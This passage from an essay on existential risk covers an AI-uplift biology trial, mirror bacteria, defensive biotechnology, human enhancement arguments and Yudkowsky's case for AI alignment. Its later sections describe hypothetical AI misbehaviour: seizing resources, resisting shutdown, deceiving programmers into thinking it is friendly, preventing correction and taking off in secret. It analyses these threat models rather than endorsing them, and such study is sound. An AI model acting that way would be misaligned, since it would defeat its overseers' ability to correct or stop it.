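AI could increase N if it allowed people without training to do work that now takes years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

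Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing genetic sequences.

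The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

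The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, because the laboratory was already fully equipped and nobody had to combine the steps into a single project. But it may also understate the danger, because participants had four hours of training in how to use AI and developers have since released more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also recruited only novices, so it did not measure how much AI would help people with laboratory experience who can recognise a wrong answer, and who are the most likely to turn a small improvement into a working weapon.

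### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create a mirror bacterium, recommended against making one.

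Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria that entered the body through ordinary cuts or the gut lining. The viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They stress that their analysis is uncertain, and most of them were sceptical of the danger at first.

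Whether mirror bacteria could find enough food in the wild is disputed. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study suggesting that they would struggle without large supplies of mirror-image sugars and amino acids. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that these are common enough in nature. Modeling can make an invasion look less likely, but the decisive test would be to release mirror bacteria, which everyone wants to avoid.

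Engineers could make mirror bacteria, like replicators with a "vitamin architecture", depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues answer that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that anyone who had the bacteria could remove it fairly easily. If the bacteria were released, few existing antibiotics would work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Researchers should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but they probably could not protect every threatened species.

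This is a strong case for relinquishment. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. Creating them would require large investments and is probably at least a decade away, so N is currently zero. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that further progress could lower the cost and allow a wider range of people to try. A ban is easiest to enforce before that happens. Bill Joy wanted limits on the pursuit of dangerous knowledge, and here many of the scientists who would have to accept the limits are asking for them. Their restraint is only weak evidence against Max More's claim that people will never give up a dangerous technology, because More was thinking of technologies that promise wealth, health or military power.

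The scientists faced a mild form of Szilard's dilemma, because a public warning also tells malicious people what to look for. They published the warning anyway, along with a 299-page technical report. The long lead time makes this reasonable, since governments and funders can respond to the warning before anyone can carry out the idea.

The response to mirror life has been unusually quick for a technology that does not exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a first step towards regulation. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and two philanthropic funders said they would not support work aimed at creating mirror organisms, as ECOticias reported. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on laws and treaties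 now, because they take a long time, and treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies". The scientists who raised the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Researchers disagree about which work on mirror life should be off limits. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu is trying to build one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* quotes his argument that mirror-image research could lead to enzymes that break down plastic, though he also warns that mirror molecules could be toxic. Banning only mirror organisms would sacrifice very little, while extending the ban to their components would give up some benefits but leave a later government or terrorist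 with more steps to complete.

### Defence-first biology

Differential technological development is more promising against most other pathogens, because defenders can use early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Some of these defences work even if nobody has identified the disease.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier is 32 times smaller. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, which could reveal even a virus that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. Bostrom's "doomsday virus" combines such a delay with a high death rate.

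Good masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne microbes can slow many diseases at once. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without these measures. If masks prevent half of these infections, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing. If cleaner air then prevents half of the rest, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. This assumes that the two measures work independently and that people use them wherever they meet. Neither measure would do much against a disease that spread through food or insects.

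Vaccines can protect people better than filters and masks, but usually only against a particular disease and after months of development and manufacture. Some vaccine research also requires scientists to study how dangerous pathogens behave, which makes it more open to dual use than work on air filters. These drawbacks are a reason to fund filters and masks early, even if a vaccine would eventually save more lives.

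Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, developed the general policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish between technologies that defend against a danger, technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk. Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules is a substitute, because it removes the main practical reason to create mirror bacteria. The policy can work only if people can anticipate which technologies will be harmful and have some influence over when they are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible and that changing the order of development can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

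Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders, especially those that do not require a central authority to decide who can be trusted. For example, an air filter in a school protects everyone inside, whatever their politics, and gives nobody power over them. His approach avoids Bostrom's exception for supposedly responsible countries and is much easier to reconcile with a free society than the freedom tag.

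Defence can also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report from the research institute RAND that treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. People who are willing to die may abandon a plan they expect to fail, even though, as Bostrom points out, the threat of punishment will not deter them.

The same RAND report also recommends controls on some of the biological tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances, which implies that defence alone will not be enough. Bostrom, too, accepts that differential development cannot solve a problem in which destruction always remains easier than protection. Mirror bacteria may be such a problem, because air filters cannot protect a forest.

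## Enhancing human beings in order to survive: Mark Walker's argument

In *Ship of Fools*, a 2009 essay for the online magazine *The Global Spiral*, the philosopher Mark Walker argued that civilisation's best chance of survival is to create posthumans who are wiser and more virtuous than anyone alive today. His proposal differs from measures such as vaccines, air filters and research bans, which protect people as they are now.

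### Walker's three options

Transhumanists usually recommend enhancement for its benefits. Walker sets those benefits aside to answer the objection that creating posthumans is a reckless experiment. *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, a post in the religious magazine First Things, reprints the passage stating his thesis. He grants that the experiment may be very dangerous, but thinks not trying is even more dangerous, because technological advances make it highly probable that "a human-only future will end in extinction".

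Walker distinguishes world-engineering, which changes people's surroundings (for example, with a new crop), from person-engineering, which changes people themselves (for example, by altering genes that affect intelligence). Humanity can relinquish dangerous technologies, keep them but leave human nature alone (which he calls "steady as she goes"), or pursue both kinds of engineering, as transhumanists want. Walker rejects the first two options, which leaves transhumanism.

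Verdoux quotes Walker's case against relinquishment at length. Walker argues that to be completely safe from genetic engineering, governments would have to destroy the existing tools and knowledge as well as stop new research. He compares this with Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because people everywhere knew how to brew and had the simple equipment they needed. He thinks amateur biologists are now in the same position. The policy would also have to be worldwide, and countries with advanced genetic technology would not give it up without good assurances that all the others were doing the same.

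Complete safety is a high standard, however, and a ban that only delays a weapon can still save lives. Prohibition is also a poor comparison for something like a mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet.

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama represents the "steady as she goes" position. He argued in 2002 that liberal politics depends on a shared human essence that gives everyone equal worth, so altering people would undermine their equal rights. Walker objects that Fukuyama does not address dual use. Scientists who develop genetic engineering for medicine also produce knowledge that a terrorist could use to end civilisation, even if nobody alters a human being.

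Walker reduces the fear of new technology to the fear that stupid people may cause a disastrous accident and vicious people may attack on purpose. He argues that the best leaders for such a dangerous period would be the brightest and most virtuous, and he expects these to be posthumans. He also thinks that creating posthumans would add little risk, because if ordinary people will soon be able to destroy civilisation, a wicked posthuman could not do much worse. According to The New Atlantis, an American journal whose *Futurisms* blog criticises transhumanism, Walker believes that humans have almost reached the limit of their capacity for evil.

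But risk depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be. A wicked posthuman who could do no more damage than a human might still be much more likely to succeed.

### Rational capitulationism

Verdoux turned Walker's case into a more pessimistic one and called it "rational capitulationism". "Philippe Verdoux" was a pen name of Émile Torres, who later became a leading critic of transhumanism. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

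1. The transhumanist programme would make self-annihilation more likely than it is now.
2. The alternatives would almost certainly increase the danger even more.
3. Anyone who wants to keep the increase as small as possible should therefore choose transhumanism.

Few defenders of transhumanism would concede the first premise. Verdoux accepts it because the transhumanist programme calls for faster progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the sources of the worst dangers.

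Verdoux adds two reasons to those Walker gives for the second premise. A ban on a whole field would leave it to hobbyists, who would be more dangerous than professionals in a controlled laboratory. A ban on person-engineering would drive that work underground, where it might produce people superior to everyone else in some important respect.

Verdoux then considers going back to hunting and gathering, an option most transhumanists would dismiss at once. Verdoux cites anthropologists who believe that people's health declined after they took up farming and did not recover until modern times. But hunting and gathering could not feed anything like the present population, and Verdoux rejects the option because the suffering it would cause is, in Verdoux's view, morally repugnant.

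That is a decisive reason not to do it, but it does not support the second premise. Hunter-gatherers could not build an engineered virus or a self-replicating machine, so they might be less likely than posthumans to wipe themselves out. A similar problem arises in *Rational Capitulationism*, a summary of the paper for a transhumanist website, where Torres (2009) rejects bans on whole technologies and on person-engineering because they seem "entirely implausible", whereas transhumanism might merely be difficult. A policy that nobody can carry out is a bad choice, but not necessarily a more dangerous one than the alternative. The conclusion is about which option is least dangerous, but one option is rejected because it is cruel and the others largely because they are impractical.

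Torres called this endorsement of transhumanism tentative, and combined pessimism about humanity's chances with enthusiasm for trying to improve them.

### Cognitive enhancement as a research priority

Verdoux has a further reason to favour enhancement. Human knowledge has grown rapidly for several centuries, but individual brains have not kept up, so each person understands a shrinking share of it. Drugs, brain implants or tissue grafts that helped people think more carefully and deeply would therefore greatly improve their ability to survive.

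In 2010, again writing as Verdoux, Torres described two obstacles to understanding existential risks that enhancement might help overcome. Some problems may have more interacting parts than one person can keep in mind. Others may be of a type that human minds cannot grasp at all, just as chimpanzees cannot learn a human language.

Torres also applied these ideas to research budgets. In 2010, Torres questioned the more than $6 billion spent on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Torres thought the money would have done more good if governments had spent it on studying existential risks or developing enhancement. Physicists with much longer lives would also have more time for physics, so they might lose little by waiting for the collider. Torres's article "Technology and Our Epistemic Situation: What Ought Our Priorities To Be?" appeared in the journal *Foresight*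 the following year.

This is a good argument for postponing research that can wait, but it does not show that enhancement should come before vaccines or the early detection of epidemics, which need many of the same biologists. People can also work together, without enhancement, to solve problems too large for one person to understand. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands working together can build a safe one. Cooperation may not help with dangers that no human can grasp, but nobody can give a clear example of one, so it is hard to know how much money to spend on them.

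### Missing options and missing numbers

Walker argues by elimination, which works only if his list of options is complete. He does not list differential technological development as a separate option, and Verdoux mentions Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment only in a note. Yet a government could fund air filters, license DNA synthesis and ban mirror bacteria without altering any human genes. Walker may be right that Fukuyama had no plan for dual use, but other opponents of enhancement can adopt one.

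The transhumanist programme would not remove the dual-use danger either. The same laboratories would produce the same knowledge, and ordinary humans would still have access to it. Any gain in safety would have to come from how posthumans responded to the danger.

A simple calculation shows how large that gain must be. Let r be the chance of extinction without enhancement, and d the chance that the attempt to create posthumans itself causes extinction. If it does not, suppose that the posthumans remove a fraction f of the original risk. Enhancement improves the chance of survival only if

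d < fr / (1 − r + fr)

If r is 30% and posthumans would remove a third of it, creating them is worthwhile as long as d is below 12.5%. If r is 3%, d has to be below about 1%. Walker's case is therefore much stronger if extinction is otherwise very likely, as he believes.

Verdoux cites several estimates of the chance of extinction but gives none for d or f. The second premise compares the risks of different programmes, so without these figures it is only an assertion. A reader commenting on The New Atlantis post made a related complaint about the main danger in Walker's argument, a malicious amateur who creates a virus that kills everyone. The reader saw no sign that Walker had consulted experts about how serious the threat was. The evidence on biological attack is still too limited to estimate r.

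### Whether posthumans would be wise and whether they would govern

The New Atlantis suggests that Walker's case might be a tautology, since smarter and more virtuous beings would of course do smarter and more virtuous things. But people can only try to create such beings, and they may end up with posthumans who are clever but selfish, or no wiser than anyone else.

In the same post, the blogger asks whether humans would recognise posthuman virtue. The blogger's cat does not understand that eating less is good for her, and humans might understand posthuman kindness no better. The problem is serious if posthumans are as far above humans as humans are above cats. It is much smaller if they resemble the most intelligent and decent people alive today, but then they would also add less to what such people can already do. Walker's argument requires posthumans different enough from humans to make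 civilisation much safer and similar enough for humans to judge whether they are succeeding.

The New Atlantis also doubts that posthumans would lead human civilisation through the danger, because they might replace it. First Things makes the same point more sarcastically, saying that the only way to save humanity is apparently for humans to get rid of it themselves. But humans and posthumans could live side by side. Even if posthumans did replace humans, Bostrom would not count it as an existential catastrophe so long as the posthumans flourished.

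Walker's claim about the limits of evil is the least convincing part of his case. The New Atlantis points out that neuroscience may lead to new ways of causing pain and degradation, and that attempts to create posthumans could make this worse. Keeping people alive and in agony for centuries would arguably be worse than killing them. If so, the worst result of creating posthumans is worse than extinction, and Walker cannot treat the downside as fixed.

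Even good posthumans would need power to lead civilisation. The reader who commented on The New Atlantis asked why the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world today, and why this would change if engineers had created them. Voters might not recognise posthumans' virtue and might reject them, and if posthumans seized power, people would have good reason to doubt their virtue. They could still be useful as scientists and advisers, as the biologists who warned about mirror life have been, but unenhanced politicians would make the final decisions.

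### Intelligence without virtue

Walker wants posthumans to be both smarter and more virtuous. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, neither of whom opposes enhancement in principle, argued in 2008 that greater intelligence without greater virtue would make the world more dangerous. Smarter people would speed up science, including the discovery of new weapons, and moral progress would not keep pace. Even if most people used the discoveries well, a small, malicious minority could cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu concluded that scientists should either slow down cognitive enhancement or speed up research on moral enhancement, such as ways to strengthen people's altruism and sense of fairness.

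For example, if cognitive enhancement doubled the number of people who could make a weapon, their average willingness to use it would have to fall by about half just to keep the risk of an attack the same.

The British philosopher John Harris replied in 2011 that cognitive enhancement alone is enough to make people morally better. Racists, for instance, often hold false beliefs about other groups, and someone who reasons well is more likely to recognize that those beliefs are false. He also feared that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy people's freedom to choose what is right.

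Harris's argument is convincing when the danger comes from error. A scientist who reasons better is less likely to release a virus by mistake or to dismiss a colleague's warning. But someone can understand that an act is wrong and still do it. The scientists in Aum Shinrikyo were already intelligent, and greater intelligence might have made their biological attacks succeed.

The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it, and Persson and Savulescu argued that it should be compulsory. That would let officials decide what counts as virtue, and a dictator might decide that it means obedience. Even if moral enhancement worked, it might not much reduce the danger from the worst weapons, since Bostrom expected little benefit from halving the number of people willing to use them. No one yet knows how to make people reliably virtuous by biological means, and finding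 out would require the sort of scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu want to slow.

Their warning implies that the order of research into enhancements also matters, though it does not refute Walker. Geneticists already have rough methods of predicting intelligence, while virtue is much harder to define, measure or predict. On present evidence, enhanced intelligence, the more dangerous half of Walker's programme, would arrive before enhanced virtue.

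### How long embryo selection takes

Clinics can already offer a weak form of cognitive enhancement through embryo selection. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test their DNA and transfer the one with the best predicted score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points on average. They assumed that genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

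That calculation treats the genetic test as perfect. If the correlation between the predicted and actual genetic differences were only 0.4, for example, every gain would shrink to 40% of its ideal value:

| Number of embryos | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |

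Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, and most couples produce far fewer than 100. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the tests then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect was promising more than six. By August 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, several companies were selling parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. Children born from these embryos are far too young for anyone to have compared the predictions with their adult test scores.

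A small rise in average intelligence can produce a proportionally larger rise in the number of exceptionally intelligent people. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 0.135% of people score above 145. If selection raises the average by five points and changes nothing else, the proportion rises to about 0.38%, nearly three times as many. But 10,000 selected births a year would add only about 25 people above 145. If the same scale applied worldwide, about 175,000 such people would be born every year anyway. Embryo selection would have to become very common, or much more powerful, before it noticeably increased the number of brilliant scientists.

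Shulman and Bostrom considered a more powerful method, in which laboratories turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, create new embryos and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might in theory add several times as much as one round, though less than 65 IQ points. No clinic can yet do this for humans.

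Any form of selection also takes a long time to work. A child whose parents choose an embryo in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a doctorate around 2054. Walker's posthuman leaders would presumably need longer. The children can do nothing about disasters that happen before they grow up, and the research that makes their selection possible may increase the danger in the meantime.

The delay is less damaging to Walker's case if the danger will last a long time. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year. The chance of surviving a century is then about 37%. If enhanced people halved the annual risk after 25 years, that chance would rise to about 53%. Enhancement would not reduce the 22% chance of extinction during the first 25 years, so other defences would have to.

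### Smarter people as an answer to AI risk

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence now hope enhancement will help them control it. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent years working on AI safety, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote technologies for making future generations smarter. He hopes such people could solve problems that researchers have not. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also favour research on raising human intelligence, along with an international halt to work on superintelligence.

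Without a halt, embryo selection would probably come too late. The laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter thought that companies might be close to automating AI research. Even if that happened ten years later than they expected, a child selected today would still be at primary school. The reader who commented on The New Atlantis expected machines to become more intelligent long before anyone could engineer a significantly more intelligent human, and so far has been right.

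Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. Verdoux had drugs, implants and tissue grafts in mind, and some recent proposals involve editing genes in the adult brain. None of these methods has produced a large, lasting increase in the intelligence of healthy adults. And a treatment that worked could help the engineers racing to build more powerful AI as much as the people trying to make it safe.

Walker turned to enhancement because he thought nobody could enforce relinquishment. Using embryo selection against the risk from AI reverses his reasoning, because the selected children could help only if governments first held back AI for twenty years or more. Unenhanced researchers would have those years too, so the children would matter only if they could solve problems that those researchers had not solved by then.

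## Superintelligence: Yudkowsky's argument for solving alignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, but at 17 he hoped to build one as quickly as possible. In *Sites*, an email announcing his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) told readers that the "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By "the Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Six years later he decided that his plan would have killed everyone, including him. He has argued ever since that nobody should build a superintelligence before solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

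### The plan to get there first

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of essays about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky describes his youthful belief that a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it so. When someone told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he dismissed this as denial. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he assumed that much greater intelligence would bring much greater morality.

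By 1997 Yudkowsky also had an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, that building a superintelligence was the right choice whatever the truth about morality. If life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so building a superintelligence cannot be wrong. If life does have a meaning, a superintelligence could find it, which philosophers have failed to do in 2,500 years. Building one is therefore never the worse choice and may be the better one. The argument overlooks the possibility that human survival matters and that a superintelligence could know this without caring. He later realised he had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it.

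In an email from about December 1998, Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI a fixed set of values. He wrote that the programmers might choose the wrong values, or that two of the values might conflict, which he thought would be dangerous. This was a sensible worry, and he continued to hold it. But his alternative was to let the AI find the moral truth itself, which is safe only if an AI that finds the truth will act on it.

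Yudkowsky first took extinction seriously in 1997 or 1998, according to *Raised in Technophilia*. While arguing with people who thought it would be easy to defend against molecular nanotechnology, he noticed that all intelligent life on Earth was at stake. He still wanted to rush AI, but his reason changed from its benefits to having it arrive before nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reports that he put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more. He regarded regulation as an obstacle and was prepared to evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.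 In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, where a small private team was to build the seed AI. In 2002 Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, though he accepted that superintelligence was dangerous.

### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky moved from haste to alarm in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he accepted that an AI might be hostile or simply uncaring, and described how to design a benevolent one. His term "Friendly AI" has much the same meaning as "alignment". But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he had acknowledged the problem without really believing that he could fail.

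Yudkowsky's view changed in late 2002, when he began to think of intelligence as optimisation and asked what his 1997 designs would have done. He uses "optimisation process" to mean something that steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. His example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict each turn but can predict that they will reach the airport. A superintelligence's individual steps would also be hard to predict, but it would be likely to achieve its goal. Its makers would have to give it a goal compatible with human survival, because greater intelligence would only make it achieve the wrong goal faster.

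Yudkowsky also saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller. He had believed speed was justified because so many lives were at stake and rival projects might be less careful. But if the task requires more care than any team takes, even the most careful team will fail.

Yudkowsky reached his new view by reasoning rather than experiment, much as he had reached the old one. A reader of the 2008 essay asked how far his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong about superintelligence before, though he had also shown that he could abandon a position he had built his life around.

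The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed its purpose too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues state that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter.

### The four steps of the argument

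Yudkowsky made the case at length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes.

Yudkowsky argues first that intelligence does not bring good goals. In the draft of the chapter, he points out that people everywhere share a brain design because they share an evolutionary history (Yudkowsky, 2006). An AI need not share that design, and two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. A smarter AI would not necessarily correct its goals either. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. An AI would have the same kind of reason to keep its goals, whether they were harmful or good. He therefore rejects the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because a machine could always rewrite its own code.

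This step does not show that an AI would do any harm, because the ability to wipe out humanity does not give it a motive to do so. Yudkowsky himself warns against the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the assumption that a superintelligence will build city-sized cheesecakes because it could.

The next step in the argument gives the machine a motive, because most goals make resources and self-preservation useful. The machine in Bostrom's 2002 example, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, can calculate more if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. People are therefore both an obstacle and a source of materials, even though the machine has no reason to hate them. In a summary posted on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a machine that makes paperclips, and adds that it would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. In reply, the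 economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other ways of stating the first step too full of jargon to judge. The reasoning is strongest for goals without a limit. A machine that only had to calculate a million digits of pi and then stop would gain much less from taking over the world.

Yudkowsky's third claim is that people may not get a second attempt. Programmers can correct a weak system when it misbehaves, but a much more capable one might prevent them. Good behaviour in the laboratory would not prove that a system would remain safe as it became more capable. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might please people while that was the only way to produce smiles, but later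 fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's comparison with a faulty image classifier did not apply to this kind of learning in general. He had also replaced the proposal with one in which people's agreement trains the machine's idea of happiness. That is a better target, but a machine good at manipulating people could also get them to agree.

The change from weak to strong might also be sudden. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built layer by layer until a chain reaction could sustain itself. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total and the process dies out. If the figure is 1.0006, there are about 400 improvements per round after 10,000 rounds and 160,000 after 20,000. The example shows how much a tiny difference can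 matter, but not that any AI will cross the threshold, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of how close one might be.

Capability research can succeed without alignment research. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding of it, so engineers with enough computing power may not need much understanding either. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI but does not help anyone choose its goals. Researchers who fail at both capability and alignment can try again, but succeeding at capability while failing at alignment is fatal. That is the outcome to expect if capability comes first.

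Yudkowsky's forecasting record on this point is mixed. In 1999 he expected a seed AI to require a great deal of brilliant design, and dismissed the idea that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Modern AI owes much more to hardware and simple principles than he expected. But this strengthens the last step of his argument, because companies have built very capable systems whose inner workings they only partly understand.

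The third step is the weakest. If dangerous systems become more capable gradually and people can recognise and correct the failures, the other three steps describe an expensive engineering problem. The argument does not give a probability of extinction, which researchers have tried to estimate in surveys.

### From a race to a halt

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky still hoped that a small group would build the first Friendly AI. He thought halting a technology usually required unanimous agreement, which was impossible to get. He also doubted that controls on supercomputers would help, because ordinary computers were everywhere and kept getting faster.

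Yudkowsky has since given up that position too. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The international halt they call for would include monitoring of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI.

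Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can simply read its goals from the numbers. They compare this with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, an AI's training might leave it with preferences that fit its makers' wishes only until it has new options.

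A halt is more practical now than it looked in 2006, because the largest training runs need data centres that inspectors could find. But Yudkowsky's old doubt still applies in the long run, because a ban will become harder to enforce every year if better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need some way to use the time a halt would provide, which is one reason they favour research on raising human intelligence.

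### Hanson on sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress online in late 2008. Hanson doubted that one project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would secretly use its tools to improve one another and then emerge to dominate the economy. He argued that an investor would want to know why UberTool's private improvements should outpace everyone else's combined. Hanson compared UberTool to the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help his own staff build better ones. Engelbart's group invented the computer mouse, but other companies took up its ideas, and the group never became dominant itself.

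Hanson expected most AI progress to come from many modest improvements in many places, with companies copying or trading them. In that case no system would get far ahead of the others, and people would have time to find and fix mistakes.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains are not radically different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities. A modest change in design may therefore have huge effects. Engelbart's tools also left his staff's brains unchanged, while an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. Even a takeoff lasting years might be dangerous. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

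So far, events have favoured Hanson. AI has improved in public over many years, several companies have models of similar ability, and no single project has left the rest of the economy behind. But today's systems still depend heavily on human researchers, and the laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter thought that this might soon change. If it does, Hanson's view could prove wrong over the next five years, even if it has held for the past twenty.

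Gradual progress would not by itself make AI safe, either. If all the leading companies use similar training methods, their systems may share a hidden flaw, in which case one company's system would not protect people from another's. Slow progress helps only if failures become visible while people can still act on them.

### Goertzel's open AI and his "AI Nanny"

Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist AI researcher and former director of research at the Singularity Institute, rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea" in a 2010 blog post. This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without proof of its safety will almost certainly end humanity. He complained that the institute had never published a full argument for it. He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be dangerous, but argued that programmers would not pick one at random and would teach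 an AI human values as it developed among people. He thought researchers should build simple general-purpose AIs, study them and base a theory of safety on what they learned.

Goertzel's point about randomness is good, and language models partly support it. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss ethics fluently, which makes it much less likely that a future AI will fail to understand what people want. Yudkowsky replies that understanding people's wishes is different from being motivated by them. For example, people know that natural selection favours having many surviving children, but most use contraception anyway.

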